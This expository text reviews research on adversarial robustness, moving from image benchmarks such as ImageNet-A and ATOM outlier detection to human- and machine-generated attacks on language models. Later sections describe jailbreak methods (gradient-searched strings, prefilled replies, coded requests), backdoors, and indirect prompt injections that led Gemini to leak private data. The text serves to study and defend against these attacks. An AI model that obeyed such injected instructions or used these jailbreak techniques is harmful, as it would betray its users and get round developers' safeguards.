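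Even after varied training, networks remain vulnerable to some attacks, and average accuracy doesn't show this. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested networks trained on a single attack, with and without several kinds of penalty, against twelve attacks. The best average accuracy was 52.06%, but when the attacker could choose the most damaging of the twelve for each image, none of these networks exceeded 8.36%.

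## Experiments with naturally hard images and outliers

Networks also fail on unaltered photographs. A developer can collect these failures by running a classifier on many labelled photographs and keeping the ones it gets wrong.

### How ImageNet-A was built

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 naturally hard photographs. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out those that are easy to confuse, so that most errors would be glaring, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle.

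1. They downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, using the labels that users had given them.
2. Two ResNet-50 classifiers examined ten crops of each photograph. The team discarded the photograph if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, so that the errors would be varied.
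4. Graduate students picked out clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, the team began with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the classifiers left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80 of those. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

Many of the errors come from classifiers relying on the background. They mistook a hummingbird feeder for a hummingbird and associated snow with shovels. They labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Many of these photographs are probably atypical too, but the team selected them because a classifier got them wrong, not for their memorization value.

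### The first results

DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images in ImageNet-A, classified only about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. Different networks therefore share many weaknesses. But the 2% does not measure how often networks fail in practice, because the images were heavily filtered. The filter removed nearly nine tenths of the dragonfly photographs, for example.

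Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%, a difference of about 37 photographs. In an earlier version of the paper, it raised another network's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 1.31% to 2.69%, while accuracy on standard pictures fell from 89.22% to 81.88%. Neither change on ImageNet-A matters much, because all four scores are close to zero.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images as the usual training set, helped more, raising accuracy by 9.24 points to 11.41%. Changing the network could help as much. A 152-layer ResNet scored 6.1%, compared with 1.9% for a 34-layer one. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation, a module that uses information from the whole image to adjust the network's internal values, raised a large ResNeXt's accuracy by about 10 points, but by less than one point on standard images.

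### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that a Meta network with 1.9 billion weights in its image encoder reaches 92.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A, slightly above the estimate for people. The network learned from 5.4 billion images paired with text, and it classifies an image by comparing it with the written class names.

*DINOv3* (2025) compares different kinds of pretraining by freezing each pretrained network and training only a linear classifier on top, using ordinary ImageNet images.

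| Network | Pretraining data | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Images with text | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 86.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 84.6% |
| ViT-22B | Labelled images (slightly different test) | 83.8% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 81.7% |
| Franca | Images only | 56.5% |

Networks can therefore do well on ImageNet-A without text or labels in pretraining. Architecture alone is not enough, since DINOv2 and Franca use the same size and type of network but their scores differ by 25 points.

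*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar comparison, with a simple classifier trained on 16 ordinary ImageNet images per class. The classifier scored 47.6% on top of an early CLIP network and 62.0% on top of a Perception Encoder of about the same size. It scored 88.1% with higher-resolution images and a Perception Encoder more than three times as large. Better pretraining added about 14 points, and size and resolution together added 26 more. The smaller Perception Encoders were also trained to imitate the largest one, so their scores partly reflect its training.

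The training recipe also matters. Bolya and colleagues changed theirs one step at a time, keeping the data and compute budget fixed, and measured average accuracy on six test sets, including ImageNet-A and the standard ImageNet test. Training on sharper pictures at the end raised this average by 1.4 points but accuracy on the standard test by only 0.5. Doubling the batch size, which also doubled the number of samples the network saw, raised the two figures by 1.1 and 0.6 points. The network has to match each picture with its own text among all the texts in the batch, so a larger batch is more likely to contain a wrong text that nearly fits. This is the closest the recipe comes to training on hard examples, and no step involved collecting photographs that the network had misclassified.

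Some of the gain may come from having seen the test images during pretraining, since the ImageNet-A photographs were already on the web and a collection of billions of web images may include some of them. The test is still hard for networks without such pretraining. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports 1.92% accuracy for a small network trained on labelled images, and 2.94% when a language model guided its training.

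High accuracy on ImageNet-A does not imply robustness to adversarial attacks. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), a CLIP network correctly classified 50.1% of the unaltered photographs but none under attack.

### Training on hard images

Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 photographs, and found no clear improvement on the remaining 20%. This is the most direct test of training on natural images that models misclassify.

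The way they built the dataset may partly explain this. Feldman and Zhang found that an unusual training picture mostly helps with test pictures that look like it. ImageNet-A has about 38 photographs per class, and the limit on repeated confusions keeps them varied, so most test photographs would have had no close match in the training part. Training on hundreds of photographs of one kind of failure might help more, though probably only with that kind. A network with stronger pretraining might also learn more from the same 6,000 photographs.

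Another experiment tested whether training on synthetic unusual images improves accuracy on ImageNet-A. It used Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the textures of artworks so that a network has to rely on shape instead of texture. A ResNeXt-50 trained only on these images did only slightly better on ImageNet-A than one trained ordinarily (2.09% compared with 1.31%), and its accuracy on standard pictures was much lower (65.87% compared with 89.22%).

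Milder changes worked better when Bolya and colleagues added them to training on billions of images. Heavy cropping, brightness and colour changes, and mirroring raised average accuracy on the six test sets by 0.7 points. Accuracy on ObjectNet, a separate set of deliberately difficult photographs, rose by 2.4 points. The changes were random and did not target known failures.

Fine-tuning can also undo some of what a network learned in pretraining. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, fine-tuning the CLIP network on ordinary ImageNet pictures raised its accuracy on the standard test from 68.35% to 81.30% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 50.1% to 36.6%. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, reached 82.5% on the standard test and kept most of the original accuracy on ImageNet-A, at 47.6%. A developer who fine-tunes a large pretrained network on a small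 collection of failures should therefore check whether it has become worse at other hard images.

### Why outliers are a different problem

A model should still label an atypical plate "plate", but an outlier belongs to none of the model's classes, so the model should flag it as unknown. For example, a picture of a bicycle is an outlier for a model that has no bicycle class.

Recognizing atypical inputs can conflict with rejecting outliers, because a detector that flags everything unusual will also flag an atypical plate. Researchers therefore measure both the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects and the share of outliers that it accepts.

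Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion test set for outliers, ImageNet-O. It has 2,000 pictures from classes outside the usual 1,000 that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of those 1,000. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles the known class "triceratops". Squeeze-and-Excitation, which added about 10 points on ImageNet-A, raised a ResNet-152's detection score on ImageNet-O only from 17.2% to 17.9%. Random guessing gives about 16.7%. A change that helps a network classify hard pictures may do little to help it recognise pictures from unknown classes.

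### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, trains a classifier on a pool of outliers as well as its usual data. A common version of the loss is

L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(z), u)

Here x is an ordinary input with label y, z is an outlier, f is the model's prediction and λ sets the weight of the second term. The target u gives every class the same probability, such as 10% each for ten classes. After training, the detector flags any input whose highest class probability is low.

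Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, tested outlier detectors on CIFAR-10. The training outliers came from a pool of 80 million small web images, and the test outliers came from six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes. They set each detector to reject 5% of ordinary pictures. A detector trained without outliers accepted 50.54% of the test outliers, while one trained with outlier exposure, which adds outliers to the training data, accepted 3.66%. Training on one collection of outliers therefore helped the detector reject very different ones. But when an attacker made small pixel changes to the test outliers, the detector trained with outlier exposure accepted 99.94% of them.

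Results on small images may not carry over to large ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure did not work on full-resolution ImageNet images.

### How ATOM selects outliers

Chen and colleagues argue that most outliers in a large pool are of little use for training a detector. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and a detector flags any number further from zero than a limit r. An outlier at 50 doesn't help in choosing r, because the detector flags it whether r is 1.1 or 10. An outlier at 1.5 helps more, because r must be below 1.5 to flag it. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.3, that outlier can become 1.2, so r must be below 1.2.

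Their method, ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining), selects outliers like the one at 1.5 and perturbs them. It gives the classifier an extra class for outliers and uses the probability of this class as the outlier score. Each epoch of training on CIFAR-10 goes as follows.

1. The program draws 400,000 random images from the pool.
2. The current network gives each image an outlier score, and the program sorts the images from the lowest score to the highest. Those with low scores are the hardest, because the network takes them for ordinary pictures.
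3. The program skips the 50,000 hardest images and keeps the next 100,000.
4. It trains the network on ordinary pictures and on the selected outliers. It uses PGD to perturb half of the images so that they look less like outliers to the network.

Skipping the hardest images makes sense because the pool contains near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures. Training on these as outliers would make the detector reject ordinary inputs, as adding an outlier at 0.9 would in the number example. With a different pool that had far fewer near-duplicates, skipping no images gave the best results.

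Chen and colleagues also prove that informative outliers can partly replace ordinary data. In their Gaussian model, each input has d numbers, and γ measures the gap between ordinary inputs and outliers. Ignoring constant factors, training a robust detector takes about d/γ² ordinary examples without outliers, and about d/γ⁴ with well-chosen outliers. If d is 10,000 and γ² is 10, the number of ordinary examples needed falls from about 1,000 to 100.

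The saving requires a very large pool. In the general theorem, the number of outliers needed grows exponentially with γ⁴, which is 100 in this example, so no real pool would be large enough. But if the informative outliers surround the ordinary data evenly and make up 1% of the pool, about 10 million outliers are enough.

### ATOM's results

The table gives the share of test outliers that each CIFAR-10 detector wrongly accepted. For the corruption attack, Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each outlier by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. They kept the version that the detector scored as least like an outlier. No detector had been trained on these corruptions.

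| Training | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Corruptions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 50.54% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.66% | 99.94% | 56.25% | 99.99% |
| ATOM without selection | 2.65% | 44.31% | 42.28% | 65.17% |
| ATOM without perturbation | 1.87% | 99.90% | 30.58% | 99.99% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 20.55% | 25.26% | 38.89% |

Perturbing the outliers was essential for robustness to pixel changes, the attack family used in training. For the corruptions, an attack family not used in training, choosing better natural examples helped more than adding adversarial ones.

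On CIFAR-100, ATOM's robustness did not transfer to corruptions. It accepted 32.30% of unaltered outliers and 38.72% of outliers with pixel changes, but 93.15% of corrupted outliers. Its success against unseen attacks therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

Chen and colleagues also varied the share of hardest images that ATOM skips. The table gives the share of outliers accepted under small pixel changes. SVHN has no near-duplicates in the pool.

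| Share skipped | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.02% | 36.80% | 68.32% |
| 12.5% | 39.61% | 20.55% | 34.66% |
| 25% | 52.39% | 24.93% | 40.37% |
| 50% | 59.72% | 22.39% | 38.72% |
| 75% | 66.20% | 21.87% | 62.66% |

The SVHN results strongly support training on the hardest outliers. On CIFAR-10, the easiest outliers worked almost as well as harder ones, and much better than the random selection that gave 44.31%. A random selection includes near-duplicates, so much of ATOM's advantage under this attack may come from leaving them out. Hard outliers still helped with unaltered and corrupted images. With the easiest outliers, the detector accepted 5.35% of the unaltered images and 41.02% of the corrupted ones, compared with 1.69% and 25.26% at the setting Chen and colleagues chose.

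They computed the pixel attacks against each finished detector, but altered only the outliers. The results therefore do not measure robustness to attacks that alter an ordinary picture so that the detector rejects it or the classifier mislabels it.

### Adversarial training under natural shift

Adversarial training may also help when test data differ from training data for natural reasons. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, studied networks that identify birds by their calls. The networks were trained mostly on close-range recordings of one bird, then tested on recordings from fixed outdoor microphones, with background noise and several species calling at once.

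Two networks, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, were trained with a version of TRADES that perturbs both the sound's spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time) and the network's weights. The perturbation budget was chosen on a separate dataset, and the networks were then tested on seven others without any attack. The score measures how well a network ranks recordings of a species above the rest, averaged over all species, with 1 being perfect. Adversarial training raised the mean score from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which improved by 0.04 to 0.07 on five datasets and stayed the same on two.

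Datasets that differed more from the training recordings tended to show larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.43. A variant that attacks the network's internal values instead of its answers helped less on average, but its correlation was 0.75. With only seven datasets, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Adversarial training made the networks only slightly more robust to attacks. Heinrich and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 1 means an attack does no harm and 0 means it destroys performance. When attacks were limited to a tenth of the perturbation budget used in training, adversarial training raised AudioProtoPNet's value from 0.03 to 0.15. At half that budget, every network was below 0.01. They trained with single-step attacks and tested with ten-step ones, which may explain the drop. The improvement on outdoor recordings therefore did not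 depend on withstanding strong attacks. Perturbing the weights may have contributed as much to that improvement as perturbing the sounds, since the comparison with ordinary training removed both at once.

Evidence from images is less favourable. Adversarial training had almost no effect on performance on ImageNet-A, and Kang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on pictures with randomly placed snow or polygons. The kind of shift may explain the difference. Background noise and a different microphone change a spectrogram in many places at once, as an adversarial perturbation does. An ImageNet-A photograph usually has an unfamiliar scene or a misleading background, and training on small pixel changes does not expose a network to either.

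## Experiments with adversarial text for language models

Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. Some classify passages, and others, including chatbots, write replies. Text has no close equivalent of the limits on pixel changes used for images, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A program that alters a text therefore can't safely assume that the original label still applies. Several research teams have instead paid people to write texts that a model gets wrong, and paid others to check the labels.

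### How people collect a model's failures

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for natural language inference in *Adversarial NLI*. In this task, a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each round of collection had four steps.

1. A writer receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that fits the label.
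2. The model predicts a label, and the writer sees its probabilities. If the prediction is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
3. If the prediction is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third settles any disagreement.
4. The team trains a new model on all the data so far and starts the next round against it.

In one example, the passage mentions a journalist's assassination, and the model failed to infer that someone had "laid waste" to him. The test sets contain only confirmed failures like this one, while the training sets also include the statements the model classified correctly.

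Nie and colleagues collected about 163,000 training examples over three rounds. Confirmed failures made up 18.3% of the statements in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages. Part of the drop after the first round is probably because the writers faced BERT in that round and a stronger model, RoBERTa, in the other two.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on each round's test set. Guessing would score about 33%. The zero is by design, because the first test set contains only statements that fooled this version of BERT.

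| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| With round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| With all three rounds added | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Most of the gain on each round's test came only after failures from that round were added to the training data. BERT trained on failures from the first two rounds still did no better than guessing on the third. The writers in that round were trying to fool RoBERTa, so BERT's low score suggests that the two models share many weaknesses.

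The added data changed RoBERTa's accuracy on two standard datasets by less than half a point. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on a separate test of numerical reasoning, but only from 61.9% to 62.2% on a test of negation. Writers had relied on numbers and quantities in 38% of the first-round failures that the team analysed, so the model may have improved most where the writers had concentrated.

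### One round compared with twenty

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned writers to write questions either with a model to fool or without one. Nie and colleagues had no matching group that worked without a model. The model answered each question by picking out words from a short Wikipedia passage, and writers working with it earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled it. The collection ran for a single round.

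The team then added about 11,300 new questions of one kind to RoBERTa's 23,100 original training questions and retrained the model. The table shows how often the retrained model gave exactly the right answer. The 12 outside datasets come from other projects and include the four listed above them. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | No addition | Ordinary questions | Random selection from writers trying to fool BERT | Only questions that fooled BERT |
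|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 15.7% | 16.1% | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| DROP (numerical reasoning, also adversarial) | 37.2% | 40.2% | 46.5% | 43.3% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 61.9% | 66.6% | 65.3% | 58.2% |
| NewsQA (news stories) | 38.6% | 44.2% | 41.6% | 33.9% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 47.5% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| Average of 12 outside datasets | 46.6% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 42.2% |

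This experiment almost directly tests collecting failures and adding them to the training data. Adding the failures helped on other adversarial questions but lowered average accuracy on the outside datasets by more than four points. With BERT, a weaker model, adding the failures raised that average from 20.2% to 29.3%, but adding ordinary questions raised it to 35.4%.

The questions that fooled BERT were also worse training data than a random selection of questions from the same writers. One reason may be that writers learn to avoid whatever the model does well. In a sample of 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an equally large sample of ordinary questions. Wrong labels may also contribute, because a question counts as having fooled the model if the writer marks the wrong answer and the model gives the right one. The team had only about a fifth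 of the questions checked.

A single round of adversarial data collection might be too short. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds of natural language inference, one a day, which was feasible because it used only ten passages. One group of writers faced a model that the team retrained after every round, another faced a model that never changed, and a third had no model. Each group produced about 7,000 statements with confirmed labels. For the test, researchers wrote about 1,000 new statements on the same passages without trying to fool any model.

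For the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. By round 20, the order had reversed. The model trained on failures of the regularly updated model reached 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. People scored 93.2%. An adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but accuracy from ordinary statements had levelled off, so buying more of them would probably have helped little.

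The examples people wrote against the updated model were more varied, with longer sentences and more distinct word pairs. They also transferred to another model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% when trained on them, compared with 84.6% on examples written against a model that never changed and 83.1% on ordinary data. This fits the difference between a fixed adversarial set and adversarial training, although here people searched for the adversarial examples.

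The advantage disappeared on two outside datasets, where all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy as no additional data. Running more rounds therefore reversed the result on new statements about familiar passages but did not make the model reason better about unfamiliar ones. With only ten passages in the training data, the experiment may have been too narrow to produce that improvement.

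### Searching for very rare failures

These studies measured average accuracy, but for some uses, one failure in a thousand is too many. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested whether human attackers could help with failures this rare.

They chose a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. A second model, the classifier, must block any continuation in which a character is newly injured. The classifier started with 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction, and the team then added failures in three stages:

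- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would rate as safe. Labellers found an injury in 46% of them.
- GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased these examples, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that still got past the classifier.
- Contractors rewrote stories with the help of a software tool, which produced another 4,904 examples.

The tool used the gradient to identify and highlight the words that most influenced the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The contractor still had to judge whether the story contained an injury. This division of labour suits text well because the program finds promising changes and the person checks that the label still applies.

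The team removed one ordinary example for each new one they added, so every version of the classifier trained on the same amount of data. They then asked contractors to attack the finished classifiers.

| Measure | Before adding failures | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary story text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
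| Time to find a new failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The contractors attacked the retrained classifier itself, so the longer times are better evidence of robustness than a test on old failures would be. Each stage of training made the tool-assisted attack slower, including the two that used no tool-assisted examples, so training on failures written in one way gave some protection against failures written in another.

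Inputs that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so retraining seems to have removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. This differs from the two-weight classifier example, where retraining opened up an attack in a new direction. A language model that has already learned a lot about injuries may have less freedom to fit the new examples in a strange way.

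However, 26 minutes is very little protection against someone who wants to cause harm. The contractors' successful attacks became milder, with injuries implied more than described, but this judgement rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. Team members who attacked the classifier themselves found more blatant failures. The results on ordinary text can't show whether adversarial training made natural failures rarer. Finding 2,447 injuries took about 100,000 labelled texts, and the classifier missed only two of them before adversarial training, so even halving the failure rate couldn't be distinguished from chance.

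### Model size and new attacks

Later work mostly replaces human writers with programs. Many of these programs write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give help it was trained to refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work.

Larger models are better at most tasks, but they are not always harder to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Without adversarial training, larger models were often but not always more robust. On the spam task, one model was easier to fool than another about a fiftieth of its size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size did not predict robustness in seven models with 3 to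 14 billion weights. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights was generally more robust than versions with 1 billion and 8 billion.

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers against an attack that uses gradients to find a short string to append to the input. In every round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or unsuccessful attacks to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each round required more.

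They also tested how far this protection extends.

| Test after training on strings at the end of the text | Result |
|---|---|
| A stronger version of the same attack | Models of all sizes kept their robustness |
| A weaker attack that builds its string differently | Models of all sizes improved strongly |
| The string placed 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness, small ones much less |
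| The string placed at the beginning | No model reliably improved |

The last result shows how narrow the gains can be. The attack still used the retrained model's gradients and inserted a short string, but in a different position. Howe and colleagues ran this version only once per model because it takes so much computation, but the failure occurred at every model size. Developers can easily train on examples with strings at the beginning of the text, but only if they anticipate that attack.

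Howe and colleagues also compared the computation that each side needs. If the attacker must spend A to succeed 2% of the time against a model whose adversarial training used D, their results roughly follow

A = c · Dˢ

where c depends on the model and s was below 1 for every model they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. The attacker therefore gains ground when both sides increase their spending equally. Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender might eventually gain the advantage if this continues. That is an extrapolation from classifiers much smaller than today's leading models. The formula also leaves out who pays how often, since a developer trains a model once but an attacker may have to repeat the search for each text.

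### Attacks on a model's internal values

Searching for attack strings is slow because text can only change by whole words or parts of words. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by changing the numbers that pass between a model's layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a version in which these changes are chosen to produce a particular harmful reply.

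Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal and ỹ a harmful answer. The model's earlier layers, f, turn the request into internal values, and its later layers, g, turn those into a reply. The attacker looks for a change δ, no longer than ε, that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The developer then adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses in spite of the change:

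min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

PGD finds the change, as it does for images. In practice, the attacker changes the values at four layers at once, with a separate limit on the change at each layer. If many different jailbreaks have similar effects inside the model, training it to resist these internal changes may also protect against jailbreaks nobody has written yet.

The training data consist of harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, all written by language models. Ordinary conversations are mixed in, or used as a reference, to preserve the model's other abilities. The data contain no jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3, an openly available chatbot with 8 billion weights. The middle column is for training on the same refusals without any attack. The last column is for training that adds latent adversarial training and a similar method that alters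 the numerical form of the input words.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search for a string | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Another gradient search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
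| Many examples of bad behaviour, plus a gradient search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone lowered most of the rates, so comparing only the first and last columns would overstate the effect of the internal attacks. The attacks still made a clear difference, especially against rewriting by another model, where refusal training alone seems to have raised the rate. Because two methods were added together, the table does not show how much of the improvement came from latent adversarial training.

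On the older Llama 2, the approach also used about one thirty-sixth of the processor time of a method that searches for adversarial strings during training. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand, although they describe working jailbreaks as relatively difficult to find. Their scores may overstate attack success because the program that graded the replies sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

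Internal attacks may be most useful when a developer cannot collect examples of a failure. For instance, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot find examples to label. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and others in which adversarial training strengthened a backdoor. In their own tests, latent adversarial training helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, although they had to know roughly what bad behaviour to look for.

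### Learning from a handful of attacks

A developer can also wait for new jailbreaks to appear, then respond quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak, including coded requests and conversations that gradually become harmful. They gave the defence only a few successful examples of each.

Their best method retrains a guard, a separate language model that checks each request before the chatbot receives it. Another language model first summarises how an observed jailbreak works, then writes about 1,000 similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The guard then trains on the new jailbreaks, the original examples and harmless requests.

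With one observed example of each kind of jailbreak, attack success fell by an average of 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) on new jailbreaks of the same kinds and by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15) on altered versions. When the guard trained on only the observed examples, the average attack success rate over both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on the full set of generated examples.

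These results are compatible with the finding that memorizing one odd plate gives almost no robustness on similar plates, because the guard learns from more than one example. The model that writes the variations has already learned a great deal about language, so it can identify the trick and apply it to other requests. An image program that rotates or blurs a plate cannot similarly identify what makes other plates hard to recognise.

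The altered jailbreaks also closely resembled the observed ones. For example, a coded request might use a different code, or a conversation might add an encoding. The experiment did not hold out a whole kind of jailbreak, so it provides little evidence of how the guard would handle an entirely new one. It also did not adapt the attacks to the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who knew how the defence worked might find ways around it, and that a rapid response comes too late if a single harmful answer can cause great damage.

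Training against an attacker that keeps changing may give wider protection than training on variations of known attacks. *CHASE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model without fixed templates, rewarding it when its attacks succeed, and trains the defending model on the attacks it finds. The paper reports that this gave broader robustness to other attacks than training on templates did. This fits the results on images, where more varied attacks also transferred better.

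### Injected instructions in Gemini

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page, hoping that a model will obey them when it reads the text for a user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions.

One team began with a wide variety of made-up conversations in which the model uses tools such as email. The team then used automated attacks to produce thousands of prompt injections that made the model send out private information. To get good replies for training, they gave the model the same conversations with an added warning and kept the replies in which it did what the user asked and ignored the injection. They fine-tuned the model on these replies and also used reinforcement learning.

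The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tool tested whether the training transferred. The table shows how often new attacks computed against each model obtained a made-up passport number.

| Attack and tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language from a branching search, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Natural language from a branching search, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
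| Natural language refined by feedback, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Natural language refined by feedback, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random-looking strings, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Random-looking strings, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average for both email and the calendar, but transfer to the new tool varied greatly by attack. Protection from random-looking strings carried over completely, while protection from the strongest natural-language attack almost disappeared. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in ways other than this training, so the comparison does not isolate the training's effect. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made natural-language attacks harder to resist, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's better.

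The team also tried 1,799 prompts with injections that it had made earlier against Gemini 2.0, using five tools left out of the training data. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. As the team acknowledges, testing only with these prompts would have made the new model look much safer than it was. Adaptive tests have generally shrunk the gains that developers report from adversarial training, often by a lot, but haven't always eliminated them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three Claude models from Anthropic. The models blocked nearly all fixed attempts to disguise a request, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

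Training worked better in combination with another defence, a warning after the retrieved text that told the model not to reveal private information. With the warning, the strongest attack on the calendar succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Without it, the rate for Gemini 2.5 was 94.6%, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning.

### Wrongful refusals

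A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers need to weigh any gain in robustness against how often the model refuses harmless requests. For a classifier such as the injury filter, the equivalent error is blocking safe text.

Ziegler and colleagues' filter blocked about a quarter of safe story text (25.5% before adversarial training and 24.5% after), because they had set it to block anything with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of containing an injury. This did little harm in their setting because the story model could write another sentence. The filter rejected 50% to 60% of proposed sentences, so the model needed two to two and a half attempts on average, and readers rated the sentences that passed about as highly as unfiltered ones. A filter that blocked a quarter of users' questions would be far more damaging, since a user cannot exchange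 one question for another.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured refusals on harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, which is a demanding test.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.4% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Refusals increased by at most 14 per 1,000 requests. On Llama 2, adding internal attacks even seems to have reduced the refusals that ordinary refusal training caused, but the results varied so much between training runs that this may be chance. Llama 3 also scored 2.5 points lower on a general knowledge test, a loss that counting refusals alone would miss.

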